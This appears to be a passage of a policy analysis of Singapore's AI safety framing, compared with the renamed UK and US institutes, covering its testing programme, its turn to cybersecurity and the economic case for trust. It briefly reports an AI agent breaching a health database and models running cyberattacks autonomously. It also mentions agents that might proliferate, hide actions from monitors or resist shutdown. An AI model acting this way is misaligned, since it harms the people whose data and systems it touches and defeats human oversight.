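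No US federal body appears on either list. The closest was New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation, in 2025. A federal official could have attended without contributing, and federal work did influence the text: the 2025 Consensus drew on NIST's work, and the companion report cites NIST's guidance on agents. The Consensus shows that American and Chinese scientists and companies agree on some research questions. It can't show that the two governments agree about AI safety, because a Chinese state institute took part but no American counterpart did.

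Few contributors came from other governments. The British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office contributed in both 2025 and 2026, although the British contingent fell from three people to one. France's institute, an Australian research agency and a Dutch ministry appear only in 2025, while India's IT ministry and the United Nations Development Programme joined in 2026. Neither the planning committee nor the steering committee had a member from a European organisation.

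The number of Singaporean names rose partly because the 2026 edition lists the secretariat and partly because more local testing firms took part. Four of the five firms that IMDA accredited in October 2026 (AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan) had people among the contributors. The 2026 edition adds a paragraph on the "important role" of independent testing providers, which it suggests could support purchasing decisions and public trust. The point is reasonable, but these firms have a financial interest in it.

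### What the participants agreed on

Contributors to both editions took part "in their individual capacities", so a researcher at OpenAI or Huawei who helped with the text did not commit the company to fund a project, share a result or delay a model. Governments made no commitments either. The lack of commitments probably made it easier for people from rival countries to contribute, since few companies would let an employee sign a binding promise at a two-day conference.

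The participants also limited the subject to technical research, excluding research on AI policy. Scientists can agree that better tests for dangerous capabilities would be useful without agreeing on who should run them or whether a failed test should block a release. According to the 2025 edition, experts disagree widely about losing control of AI, with some finding it implausible and others thinking it likely. Both groups can support research into the question.

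Casper and Mindermann write in their conclusion that not all contributors agree even on how to prioritise the research objectives. The 2026 edition highlights some topics as especially urgent, but neither edition ranks all the topics or estimates their costs. A foundation with $10 million to spend could find dozens of worthy subjects in the report and still not know whether to fund better monitoring or safer open-weight models.

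Agreement among the participants is also weak evidence of what AI scientists in general believe, because people who attend a conference on AI safety are more likely than other AI researchers to think the field is important. Seven of the people named in 2026 were from the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and one of them served in the secretariat. The writers concede that they worked in English and that contributors came from only some parts of the world.

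The 2026 edition moved closer to policy, although it still describes itself as a scientific consensus. It applies the research to seven areas for policymakers, from cyber misuse to child safety. Its conclusion calls for stronger policies and rejects the idea of AI progress as a race between global powers. These claims are more contentious than a list of research topics, so it is less clear that every contributor would endorse them.

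The same conclusion contains perhaps the best criticism of the exercise. Casper and Mindermann write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were too weak to make developers act. If that is right, more research would not have prevented those incidents, and a consensus that leaves out policy can do little about weak incentives.

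At a panel in February 2026, Teo warned that policymakers in Southeast Asia might lose interest if the discussion felt "too theoretical". She wanted to begin with harms they already face, such as abusive AI-generated images and cyberattacks. The 2026 edition gives more space to both.

### Evidence of use

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA representatives presented the Consensus as a global research roadmap and a common language for cooperation, including among Southeast Asian countries. Teo has also promoted it abroad, citing it as part of Singapore's response to unknown AI risks in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue* and mentioning it again in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*.

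All of this evidence comes from the host, and citing a document in a speech is much easier than funding the work it recommends. The most relevant evidence on funding also comes from Singapore. Teo told the February panel that responsible AI was an area of interest for fundamental research under the country's National AI R&D Plan. She did not say that the Consensus had influenced the plan, and Singapore was already funding research on trustworthy AI before the first Exchange.

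The main report of the 2026 edition, a natural place to record results from the first year, describes many technical developments since 2025 but doesn't name a grant programme, government budget or joint project that followed from the earlier priorities. A year is a short time in research funding, and a funder might have used the list without announcing it. By a third edition, though, Singapore should be able to point to some research funded because of the first two.

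## Whether the safety framing has stayed stable

Whether Singapore's safety framing has stayed stable depends on how stability is judged. Singapore still calls its institute an AI Safety Institute and has not visibly dropped any of the testing it began under that name. But its new binding requirements in 2026 were mainly about cybersecurity, and the minister who coordinates national security became a prominent speaker on frontier AI.

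### Four things that can change

A government can change an AI body's name, stated purpose, work, or powers and funding independently of the others. For example, a new minister might rename an institute while its staff keep running the same tests, or keep the name and halve the budget.

The safety framing consists of the name and stated purpose. The work, and the powers and funding behind it, show how accurate the framing is.

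A level counts as stable here if the government has not removed or shrunk what was already there. New activity does not make a level unstable, but it can change the balance. If a ministry spent S$10 million a year on safety testing, and later spent S$12 million on that and S$30 million on defending networks against AI-enabled attacks, safety spending would have grown by a fifth but fallen from 100 to 29 per cent of the total. Critics could then truthfully say that priorities had changed, even though officials had cut nothing.

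### Britain's institute: a narrower purpose, much the same testing

Peter Kyle renamed the British AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation and a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

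The government also narrowed the institute's remit, announcing that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

The institute gained a new team and excluded two subjects, although Kyle insisted that its work "won't change" and its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had concentrated on security from the start. Its core testing did continue. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before release. The AI Security Institute still describes its goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and the work it features includes experiments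 on how chatbots persuade people, which extends beyond a narrow focus on national security.

Concern about AI systems' own behaviour also continued. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. That is a reasonable worry about where the institute might go, but the partnership's announced purpose was to assess the risks of frontier AI, which is very different from using it in weapons.

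The renaming gave the institute no new legal powers. It still cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and relies on the developers' goodwill.

### The American centre: a new purpose first, less output later

The American change went further. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 3 June 2025), Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

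Several of the centre's new tasks were about competition with other countries. It was to assess the state of the international AI race, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of AI standards. It was also to look for back doors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

Much of the old technical programme remained on the same list. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines with the rest of NIST, and evaluate models for capabilities relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. The main limit was that it should concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and that wording could exclude more speculative ones such as loss of control.

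Observers disagreed about how much had changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the view that this was "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both views were defensible in the summer of 2025, because Carvao was writing about the centre's purpose and the quotation was about its work.

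The case for continuity is weaker now. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a centre that has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while others fear political interference with its findings.

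The White House has also said little about its plans. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The centre has a second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) now uses the term for the agency's research, testing and standards work in general.

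The American centre's stated purpose changed with its renaming in 2025, about a year before its public output stopped. A change in what Singaporean ministers say in 2026 might likewise not affect the testing until 2027 or later. There is no proof, however, that the renaming caused the American centre's troubles in 2026, which could owe more to the turnover of directors or the small budget.

### The Paris summit and the international network

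The British announcement came days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a declaration in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". Davies reported that the countries' stated reason was the declaration's lack of substance, which some AI experts had also criticised. The refusal therefore does not establish that either country rejected safety, and Britain continued its testing.

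The Paris summit did affect how people talked about AI safety. Max Tegmark told Davies that it had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and he praised Singapore for showing otherwise at its first Exchange two months later.

In December 2025 the word "safety" also disappeared from the name of the network that Singapore's institute belongs to. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members. In its founding statement (2024), the network promised to advance AI safety and to help address the risks of advanced AI "in order to minimize harm". A year later the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government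 attributed the change to the network's priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

The network's new name replaces a goal, safety, with a method, measurement. Members with different politics can agree on how to run a test more easily than on what the test is for. Much of the work still follows the 2024 plan, which included common practices for testing. In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics, such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full capabilities and deciding what to record. A tester could use all of this guidance for safety, national security or an ordinary product comparison.

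Singapore kept its institute's name after the network changed its own, and Canada, Japan and South Korea also still have AI safety institutes. Singapore is therefore less unusual than a comparison with London and Washington suggests. It stands out more for its programme of kits, accreditation and scientific meetings than for keeping the word "safety".

### Scoring Singapore

On the four levels, the three countries compare as follows:

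| Level | United Kingdom | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025 | Dropped "Safety" in June 2025 and changed again in 2026 | "Safety" since May 2024 |
| Stated purpose | Narrowed to serious risks, national security and crime | Shifted to innovation, competition and national security | Trust and adoption throughout, with more about security and control in 2026 |
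| Work | Continued, with a crime team added | Continued in plan; publication stopped in 2026 | Continued and expanded |
| Powers and money | No power to demand models; about US$80 million a year | Voluntary agreements; US$10 million a year | Voluntary testing; about S$10 million a year, shared with privacy research |

The British figure follows from the Associated Press's estimate that the American centre gets about one-eighth as much.

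Singapore's institute has kept the word "safety" in its name, although the period is short. Britain's institute, set up in November 2023, used the word for only about 15 months, and Singapore's has already kept it for twice as long. This would be more impressive if Singapore had given something up to keep the word, but there is little sign that it has.

The stated purpose is harder to score. In February 2026, answering a member of Parliament who asked about "rogue sentient AI", MDDI (2026) dealt with the question of sentience first. Three months later the minister addressed the second Exchange, in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026). MDDI returned to the subject of control in a parliamentary reply of 6 October, which appears in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).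 The table sets these beside earlier official wording:

| Date | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Announcement of the Digital Trust Centre | The centre would work on "trust technologies" |
| November 2024 | Founding statement of the international network, with Singapore as a member | Members "aim to advance AI safety" |
| May 2025 | IMDA's press release on the assurance pilot | Efforts to "operationalise AI safety" |
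| February 2026 | MDDI's reply on sentient AI | "There is no evidence that today's AI systems are sentient" |
| May 2026 | Teo's speech to the Exchange | Safety is "a vital aspect of our value proposition" |
| October 2026 | MDDI's reply on threats from frontier AI | "ensure that humans remain in control and accountable where it matters" |

Trust is the most constant theme. Teo told the scientists in 2026 that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would therefore "focus on creating an environment of trust". The Digital Trust Centre's objectives include strengthening Singapore's status as "a trusted hub in the digital economy", and the Singapore AISI says these objectives align with its own. Few safety institutes make their country's standing as a business hub so central to their mission.

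Teo justified oversight as a way to attract companies and researchers as well as to prevent harm. By a strict standard, this counts against the claim that Singapore has had a pure safety framing. But in her account, preventing harm is also how Singapore gets the adoption it wants, because people will rely on AI in hospitals and banks only if the systems don't harm them. The British government made much the same argument in 2025, when it predicted that its renamed institute would boost public confidence in AI and increase its use. An economic justification therefore does not distinguish Singapore from Britain.

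Britain and Singapore differ most clearly in how they treat bias. Britain removed it from its institute's focus, while IMDA ran a large red-teaming exercise on cultural bias in late 2024 and added bias in decision making to its starter kit in January 2026. If Singapore were quietly reducing safety to security, it would probably have dropped the subject. However, the second red-teaming challenge, in 2026, was about leaks of confidential data, which is closer to security.

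Otherwise the work has grown. Since 2024 Singapore has added the assurance pilot and its successor, two test kits, the accreditation programme and two scientific meetings. The institute has also continued its joint tests with foreign partners. In 2026 it contributed an essay to the network on how to test whole AI systems rather than models. The essay covers realistic test environments, representative data and measures of both the result and how the system reached it. The companies in the pilot had the same problems, so the subject fits Singapore's earlier emphasis on finished products.

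The institutes' names are now a poor guide to which of them study catastrophic risks. The British *Security* Institute and the American centre both list biological and chemical weapons among their main concerns. The Singapore AISI describes its testing as covering languages, cultures and agents, and mentions neither kind of weapon.

### Where the new powers went

The fourth level gives the best evidence that Singapore's priorities have shifted. AI testing remains voluntary, but cybersecurity rules are binding and becoming stricter.

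Owners of critical information infrastructure (the computer systems behind services such as power, banking and telecoms) must obtain a certification, the Cyber Trust mark, by the end of 2027, according to CSA. Existing law covers the designated systems, and the new requirement extends good practice to the rest of the owners' networks. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026) lists other measures from the 2026 budget debate, including stricter mandatory standards for home routers by 2027 and tougher cybersecurity regulations for telecoms operators.

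IMDA is responsible for those telecoms regulations, so it can order a phone company to secure its network, but it only encourages the company to test its customer service chatbot.

Cybersecurity law was already in place, so officials who wanted to act quickly on a new threat had an obvious instrument. AI safety never had such powers, so Singapore did not take any from it to give to cybersecurity. The gap between the two has still widened, which matters to a company with a limited compliance budget because only the cybersecurity work is compulsory.

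The government's position on AI itself shows some signs of shifting. An update to the national AI strategy promised that the government would "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", which leaves it free to regulate extensively or not at all. In July, a member of Parliament quoted this promise to MDDI (2026) and asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation.

There is less evidence about funding. Teo told the Exchange that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus, but she did not name the funders or the amounts. The decision whether to renew the Digital Trust Centre's grant in 2027 will be better evidence than any statement so far.

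### Mythos and the turn to cybersecurity

Most of the contrary evidence dates from after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software flaws. Singapore's first assessment was measured. In *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference*, Tan (2026) said that "Pandora's box has been opened" but judged that Mythos did "not yet create fundamentally new classes of attacks". He said that it reduced the time and resources attackers need, and that organisations might have minutes instead of days to fix a vulnerability.

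The government then moved quickly. Tan told Parliament on 5 May that CSA had written to the boards and senior executives of critical infrastructure owners, directing them to carry out urgent reviews (The Online Citizen, *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate*, 2026). The authorities warned the owners that their existing defences might no longer be valid and began reviewing their legal obligations (Techgoondu, *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence*, 2026). K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, regarded the telecoms sector as a "high-value target" (Galvez, *Singapore mobilizes whole-of-country response to frontier AI cyber threats*, 2026).

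In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates banks, and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) set up a banking taskforce on cyber and technology risks from AI (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience*, 2026).

Access to AI models became a concern alongside the harm they might do. After the US government barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, a member of Parliament asked in July how Singapore would secure continued access. MDDI (2026) replied that access to frontier models was helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research.

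The government used both cybersecurity and safety language across two announcements in October. On 13 October, Shanmugam launched the Cybersecurity Strategy 2026. According to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026), it commits Singapore to acting earlier, at national scale and at the speed of attackers. The government will strengthen the national cybersecurity command centre it set up in 2024, and plans a service in 2027 that blocks access to malware and phishing sites.

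AsiaOne reported that Shanmugam had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, among others, and asked for immediate transparency and early warning when something goes wrong. Asked whether everyone should have the most advanced AI cybersecurity tools, he replied, "would you give very powerful weapon systems to anyone?" This national security language is unlike any that Singapore used about AI in 2022 or 2024.

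The next day IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, along with its agent test kit and its first accredited testers. The taskforce has more than 20 members from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI. Their job is to improve the sector's response to AI-accelerated attacks, strengthen critical systems and share intelligence on new attack methods. AsiaOne reported that Ng Cher Pong presented all three announcements as parts of AI assurance.

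Describing the taskforce's work as AI safety stretches the term. A telecoms engineer who patches a switch before an attacker's AI can find the flaw is doing valuable work, but she is not checking whether an AI system performs as intended. Including it makes the safety programme look larger, even though the taskforce adds no tests of models or applications.

One incident shows how the two approaches have come to overlap. On 13 October, Shanmugam requested transparency following an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database earlier in the year. The next day, Ng cited what appears to be the same case to explain why companies should test their agents before release. The national security minister wanted to hear about such failures at once, and IMDA wanted to prevent them.

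An earlier ministry reply in Parliament was less balanced. In August a member asked about reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. MDDI (2026) referred her to Tan's reply of 5 May, which was about defending Singapore's systems. The question was about cybersecurity, and better defences do help against an AI agent that attacks without instructions. But such an attack is also a failure of the AI system, and a reply on cyber defence doesn't address why it happened or who should have caught it.

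The government's main AI strategy aims to get companies to use the technology. Safety is one part of this strategy, and probably not the largest. Yu (2026), in *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment*, describes a move from pilots toward enterprise adoption, sector-wide transformation and secure access to computing power. Teo told the Exchange that Singapore's "clear ambition" was to become a leading AI hub. Three days later, the government announced measures on AI adoption and cyber resilience together, including a guide for companies titled "Unlock Your Competitive Edge with Digital Transformation" (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2026).

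### Added, displaced or always about products?

These facts fit three accounts. Singapore may have added security to a safety programme that continues as before. Security may be displacing safety while the old name remains. Or "safety" in Singapore may always have meant dependable products, in which case there was less of a safety framing to preserve than the name suggests.

One can argue that security has been added to Singapore's safety work rather than replacing it, because the older work continues. IMDA introduced its cyber taskforce together with a new kit for testing agents, and the press described the June agreement with Microsoft as part of an "AI safety push" (CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026)). Britain's institute has also taken on a good deal of security work while still testing models for other dangers.

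Displacement has less support so far, because it requires something to have shrunk. The best evidence for it is that binding cybersecurity duties grew while AI testing stayed voluntary, and that Shanmugam has been prominent. Cybersecurity could also draw attention and staff away from AI testing, because IMDA's leaders now have a cyber taskforce to run, and some of the people who understand frontier models well enough to test them would be just as useful defending networks.

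The product account best explains the period before Mythos. The pilot, the kits and the accreditation programme all help companies release applications that work, and IMDA pairs "safety" with "reliability" in the titles of both kits. The account also explains why the framing was easy to keep, because no Singaporean minister had to defend a programme that businesses thought would slow them down. But it doesn't fully explain the agenda, since a programme aimed only at dependable products would have had little reason to test how models answer requests about violent crime, or to bring Chinese and American scientists together to discuss losing control of AI.

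The most plausible view combines two of these accounts. Singapore's safety programme was mostly about dependable products, with a smaller interest in severe risks, and in 2026 the government added a large amount of security to it. Some of the evidence that could overturn this view should arrive by the end of 2027:

| What to look for | If security was added | If security is displacing safety | If safety meant dependable products |
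|---|---|---|---|
| The Digital Trust Centre's grant | Renewed at a similar size or larger | Lapses, or goes mainly to cyber defence | Renewed, mostly for testing applications |
| IMDA's testing staff | Cyber work gets new people | Testers move to cyber work | Testers stay with companies' applications |
| Tests of bias and regional languages | Continue | Become rare | Continue while companies find them useful |
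| Tests for severe risks that few customers ask about | Grow alongside the rest | Grow only where they concern attacks | Remain rare |

The last row is the most useful because commercial demand can explain nearly everything else Singapore does. A bank will pay to learn whether its chatbot gives wrong deadlines, but it is much less likely to pay to learn whether the underlying model would hide its actions from a monitor.

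Official concern about losing control of AI appears to have grown during 2026. In February, MDDI told Parliament that it had done no specific studies on "sentient AI". In May, Teo told the Exchange that cyberattacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that experts were raising other security concerns "like loss of control". She mentioned studies suggesting that agents might try to proliferate at the expense of everything people care about. In October, MDDI told Parliament that more capable AI needed stronger safeguards and that humans must remain in control.

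The quotations make the trend look stronger than it is. The February reply is a poor baseline because it concerned sentience, and a system could evade its operators without feeling anything. The first Consensus had already discussed loss of control in 2025. MDDI's October wording is close to the advice on human accountability in IMDA's January framework for agents, which is mainly about office software taking actions it shouldn't. Teo also called loss of control a security concern, which makes it harder to tell from speeches alone whether safety or security is getting more emphasis.

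Published work would be better evidence than speeches of whether Singapore's idea of safety has changed. The institute's agent tests have so far covered fraud, leaks and mishandled data. If it tested whether a model resists shutdown or evades monitoring, and published the results with the model named, that would be good evidence that Singapore's idea of safety now extends beyond products that companies want to sell.

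## The economic explanation: trust as a condition of trade and adoption

Commercial demand can explain most of the testing that Singapore does, so perhaps the programme lasted because it pays. Josephine Teo made this case when she opened the second Exchange on 18 May 2026. Teo rejected the idea that more safety must mean less innovation, and argued that a trusted AI hub may end up attracting more business than one that is merely fast. Written out as premises, her argument is roughly this:

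1. Singapore cannot outspend the largest investors in AI.
2. It gains from AI mainly by using it, in fields such as healthcare, finance, transport and public services.
3. Businesses, agencies and citizens will rely on AI in those fields only if they have confidence in it.
4. Credible testing supplies some of that confidence.
5. A small state can supply credible testing.
6. Safety is therefore part of Singapore's "value proposition".

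The premises about Singapore's economy are well supported. There is less evidence that a lack of confidence is what holds companies back, and very little that AI companies choose Singapore because of its testing.

### Using AI rather than building it

Singapore can't win a spending contest. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round alone was larger than the national research plan that paid for the Digital Trust Centre. The committees behind the Economic Strategy Review, which finished examining the country's growth strategy in June 2026, agreed with Teo. They wrote that Singapore need not build the biggest frontier model and should become a "trusted hub" where companies develop, test and deploy AI. The committees drew their members from business, unions and the community, so these are recommendations rather than policy. The government has promised to study them, the journalist Sue-Ann Tan (2026)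 reported in *Economic review wraps up with call for Singapore to adapt faster*.

A shortage of money doesn't by itself lead to a focus on safety, though. *How Singapore can run the global AI race on its own terms* (Azil and Yap, 2026) cites Kimi in China and Sakana in Japan, which have used different methods to challenge far better-funded AI developers. Singapore could have put more money into unusual models of its own. The case for specialising in trust depends on how the country makes its money.

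Trade figures are the usual evidence for this, but some cover only goods while others include services. The Economic Strategy Review puts total trade at S$1,397.7 billion in 2025 and describes it as more than three times gross domestic product (GDP). That ratio is about right for goods and services together, but the dollar figure covers only goods. It matches the sum of goods exports (S$739.4 billion) and imports (S$658.3 billion) in the official *Main Indicators of the Singapore Economy*. For 2023, the World Bank's *Singapore Trade Indicators* put trade in goods and services at 326 per cent of GDP and trade in goods alone at 178 per cent.

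Even the correct ratio overstates how much income comes from trade, because 61.5 per cent of goods exports in 2025 were re-exports. If a trader imports a phone for S$1,000 and re-exports it for S$1,020, trade rises by S$2,020 but output rises by only about S$20. Value added is a better measure. Outward-oriented services such as finance and wholesale trade produced about 54 per cent of it in 2025, and manufacturing produced another 18 per cent. So nearly three-quarters of the economy is in sectors oriented towards foreign markets.

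These figures support the premise that Singapore gains mainly by using AI, since a bank or a port can become more productive with a model that somebody else built. They are weaker evidence that foreign customers want tested AI. A foreign buyer of memory chips has little reason to care whether the factory's scheduling software had been red-teamed, but a foreign client of a Singaporean bank might care a good deal about the bank's AI. ACCIÓ's *Singapur*, a country profile from Catalonia's trade agency, gives services exports of US$422 billion in 2025, against US$567 billion for goods. Many clients might therefore ask about AI, although many of these services, such as shipping, raise few questions about it.

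### What holds companies back

In 2024, 14.5 per cent of Singapore's small and medium-sized enterprises used AI, compared with 62 per cent of larger firms, according to IMDA figures in the Economic Strategy Review. The review's committees say that smaller firms lack money, skills and large enough datasets, and find government support schemes hard to navigate. They do not name a lack of confidence in AI, which testing would help to reduce.

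The remedies are mostly grants and ready-made products. One chain of traditional Chinese medicine clinics received a 50 per cent grant for a pre-approved customer service tool, and its bookings rose by 20 per cent. Container hauliers need shared data instead. They plan their drivers' routes without seeing congestion elsewhere in the network, and no single company has the data to fix this, so Enterprise Singapore is working with the industry to combine it. Trust does matter here, but hauliers mainly need to trust that competitors won't misuse their data, and testing an AI model can't establish that.

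Some British evidence suggests that assurance matters more in critical services, though uncertainty about it is still one of several obstacles. An interim plan for AI in Britain's electricity networks drew on more than 80 survey responses and over 40 expert interviews. *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, by the trade association techUK, reports that the plan identified uncertainty about governance and assurance as a constraint, along with poor data, difficulty moving beyond pilots, and workforce readiness.

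Teo can fairly reply that her premise is about depth of use, which these adoption figures don't measure. She wants companies and agencies to integrate AI deeply into important systems. A company may try AI with little confidence in it but need much more before letting it work unsupervised. Changi General Hospital, for example, hoped eventually to stop having a person verify every summary of a colonoscopy report. If a hospital produced 10,000 such summaries a year and each took five minutes to check, that would take more than 800 hours. The hospital could save most of that time only if a test gave its doctors good reason to stop checking every summary.

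Confidence in AI would still not guarantee an economic return. The Straits Times commentary *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026) argued that pilot projects show effort but not whether AI is creating economic value. For example, a bank could confirm that its chatbot gives accurate answers and then find that hardly anyone uses it.

Honest tests sometimes reduce confidence in AI systems instead of building it, so a government that markets its country as trustworthy has a reason to test them but also a reason to keep bad results quiet. Singapore publishes its testing methods more readily than its scores, which is consistent with both motives. In the long run, buyers may put less trust in a country that never reports a failure. The economic argument therefore favours some candour, but a government that publishes bad results faces embarrassment before it sees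 the benefits.

### Do AI companies come for the governance?

Teo told the Exchange that a company choosing a site for an AI research centre "should consider" whether the surrounding AI ecosystem is stable, trusted and well governed, but this does not show whether companies actually do so.

Many AI companies have set up in Singapore. The Economic Strategy Review mentions research labs of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, start-ups including OpenAI, Sierra and Cognition, and more than 70 companies with AI "centres of excellence". Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a start-up founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, expects its Singapore office to grow to about 20 staff. The review's committees don't show that AI testing influenced any of these decisions. Singapore also offers customers, engineers, strong universities and a base outside both the United States and China, which may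 have attracted them.

Several executives quoted in the review do credit trust. Tan Peng-Wei of the investment firm Blackstone attributes Singapore's position to its "emphasis on trust, policy clarity, and regulatory certainty". Vishal Sharma of the logistics company DSV thinks that a national brand built on trust would let Singapore "command a premium". Both sat on the review's committees, so they are not independent. They also seem to use "trust" broadly, to include dependable courts and predictable policy. Singapore had that reputation long before it began testing AI systems. It attracted S$192 billion of foreign direct investment in 2024, but it named its safety institute only that year, so the institute is unlikely to have contributed much to that total.

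The causation may even run the other way. A foreign buyer who knows little about AI testing might accept a Singaporean test report because she already trusts Singaporean institutions. If so, the country's general reputation makes its testing more valuable, and careless testing would risk some of that reputation.

The programme is cheap enough that it doesn't need to attract many companies to justify its cost. The Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant works out to S$10 million a year, and the government has committed 16 times the whole grant, S$800 million, to a single semiconductor research programme. A finance ministry would want good evidence before spending S$800 million on trust in AI, but a plausible argument may be enough for S$10 million a year. The low cost probably helps to explain why the programme lasted, since cutting it would have saved very little.

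The committees also see testing as a service to sell. They expect growing demand for "trust-based services" such as cybersecurity, AI governance, audits and assurance, and they suggest encouraging the other ASEAN countries to adapt and adopt AI Verify and Singapore's governance frameworks. This adds a motive to Teo's argument. If assurance becomes an export industry, Singapore gains when customers elsewhere ask for tests, even if the tested product is not used in Singapore. The passage on these services includes no estimate of the demand, so it is hard to know how important this motive is.

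### Why a trading state wants compatible rules

A small market can't easily impose rules of its own. If a foreign software company expects to earn S$80,000 a year in Singapore, and a test that only Singapore requires would cost it S$100,000 a year, the company will stay away. In a market fifty times as large, the same test would take 2.5 per cent of its expected earnings, and it would probably pay. Singapore's own software companies need to sell abroad early because their home market is small, so they may have to satisfy several countries' rules while they are still small.

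Singapore has responded by publishing "crosswalks", documents that match the items in AI Verify with those in foreign frameworks. IMDA and NIST completed the first in October 2023. According to MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, neither government had completed such an exercise with another before. IMDA said the crosswalk was meant to reduce what industry spends on meeting multiple requirements.

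The crosswalk from NIST (2023) matches the categories of the American AI Risk Management Framework to items in AI Verify. One category, "Govern 1", requires an organisation to have transparent and effective policies for managing AI risks. Its counterparts include safety items 4.1.1 and 4.3.1. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links the same two items to the part of the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard that covers impact assessments. A company that has documented those items can therefore reuse the work for all three frameworks.

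A simple count shows why this could be valuable. Suppose a company sells one AI product in five countries, and each country wants a test that takes 150 hours, about what the test of Tookitaki's assistant took in the pilot. The company does the common part once and the remainder five times:

| Share of the test common to all five countries | Total hours |
|---|---|
| None | 750 |
| Half | 450 |
| 80 per cent | 270 |
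| All of it | 150 |

An international standard reduces the work for governments as well. Connecting six national frameworks to one another would take 15 crosswalks, but connecting each to one international standard would take six. This gives Singapore a good reason to work through ISO, where it has also proposed the specification for testing generative AI.

The existing crosswalks save less work than the table might suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* that the 2023 crosswalk covers AI Verify's process checks but not its technical tests, because the American framework has no testing software to match them with. Most of the savings are therefore in paperwork, but the pilot's testers spent much of their time designing and running technical tests. Results from those tests may still help a company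 follow the American guidance, for example on measuring whether a system treats different groups fairly.

The overlap is also uneven. A newer crosswalk, from NIST (2025), matches each of the 212 actions suggested in the American guidance on generative AI to at least one AI Verify item. But only one action corresponds to an item on human oversight, and none to an item on reproducibility, so a company that had followed all the American guidance would still have work to do for AI Verify. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk dates from 2024, before IMDA extended AI Verify to generative AI, so it may leave out newer items.

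A crosswalk also does not oblige anyone to accept a Singaporean result, so an American customer can still insist on a fresh test. And since the American framework and AI Verify are both voluntary, a company can save more by ignoring them than by using the crosswalk. Crosswalks would become much more useful if several countries made testing compulsory and agreed to recognise one another's results.

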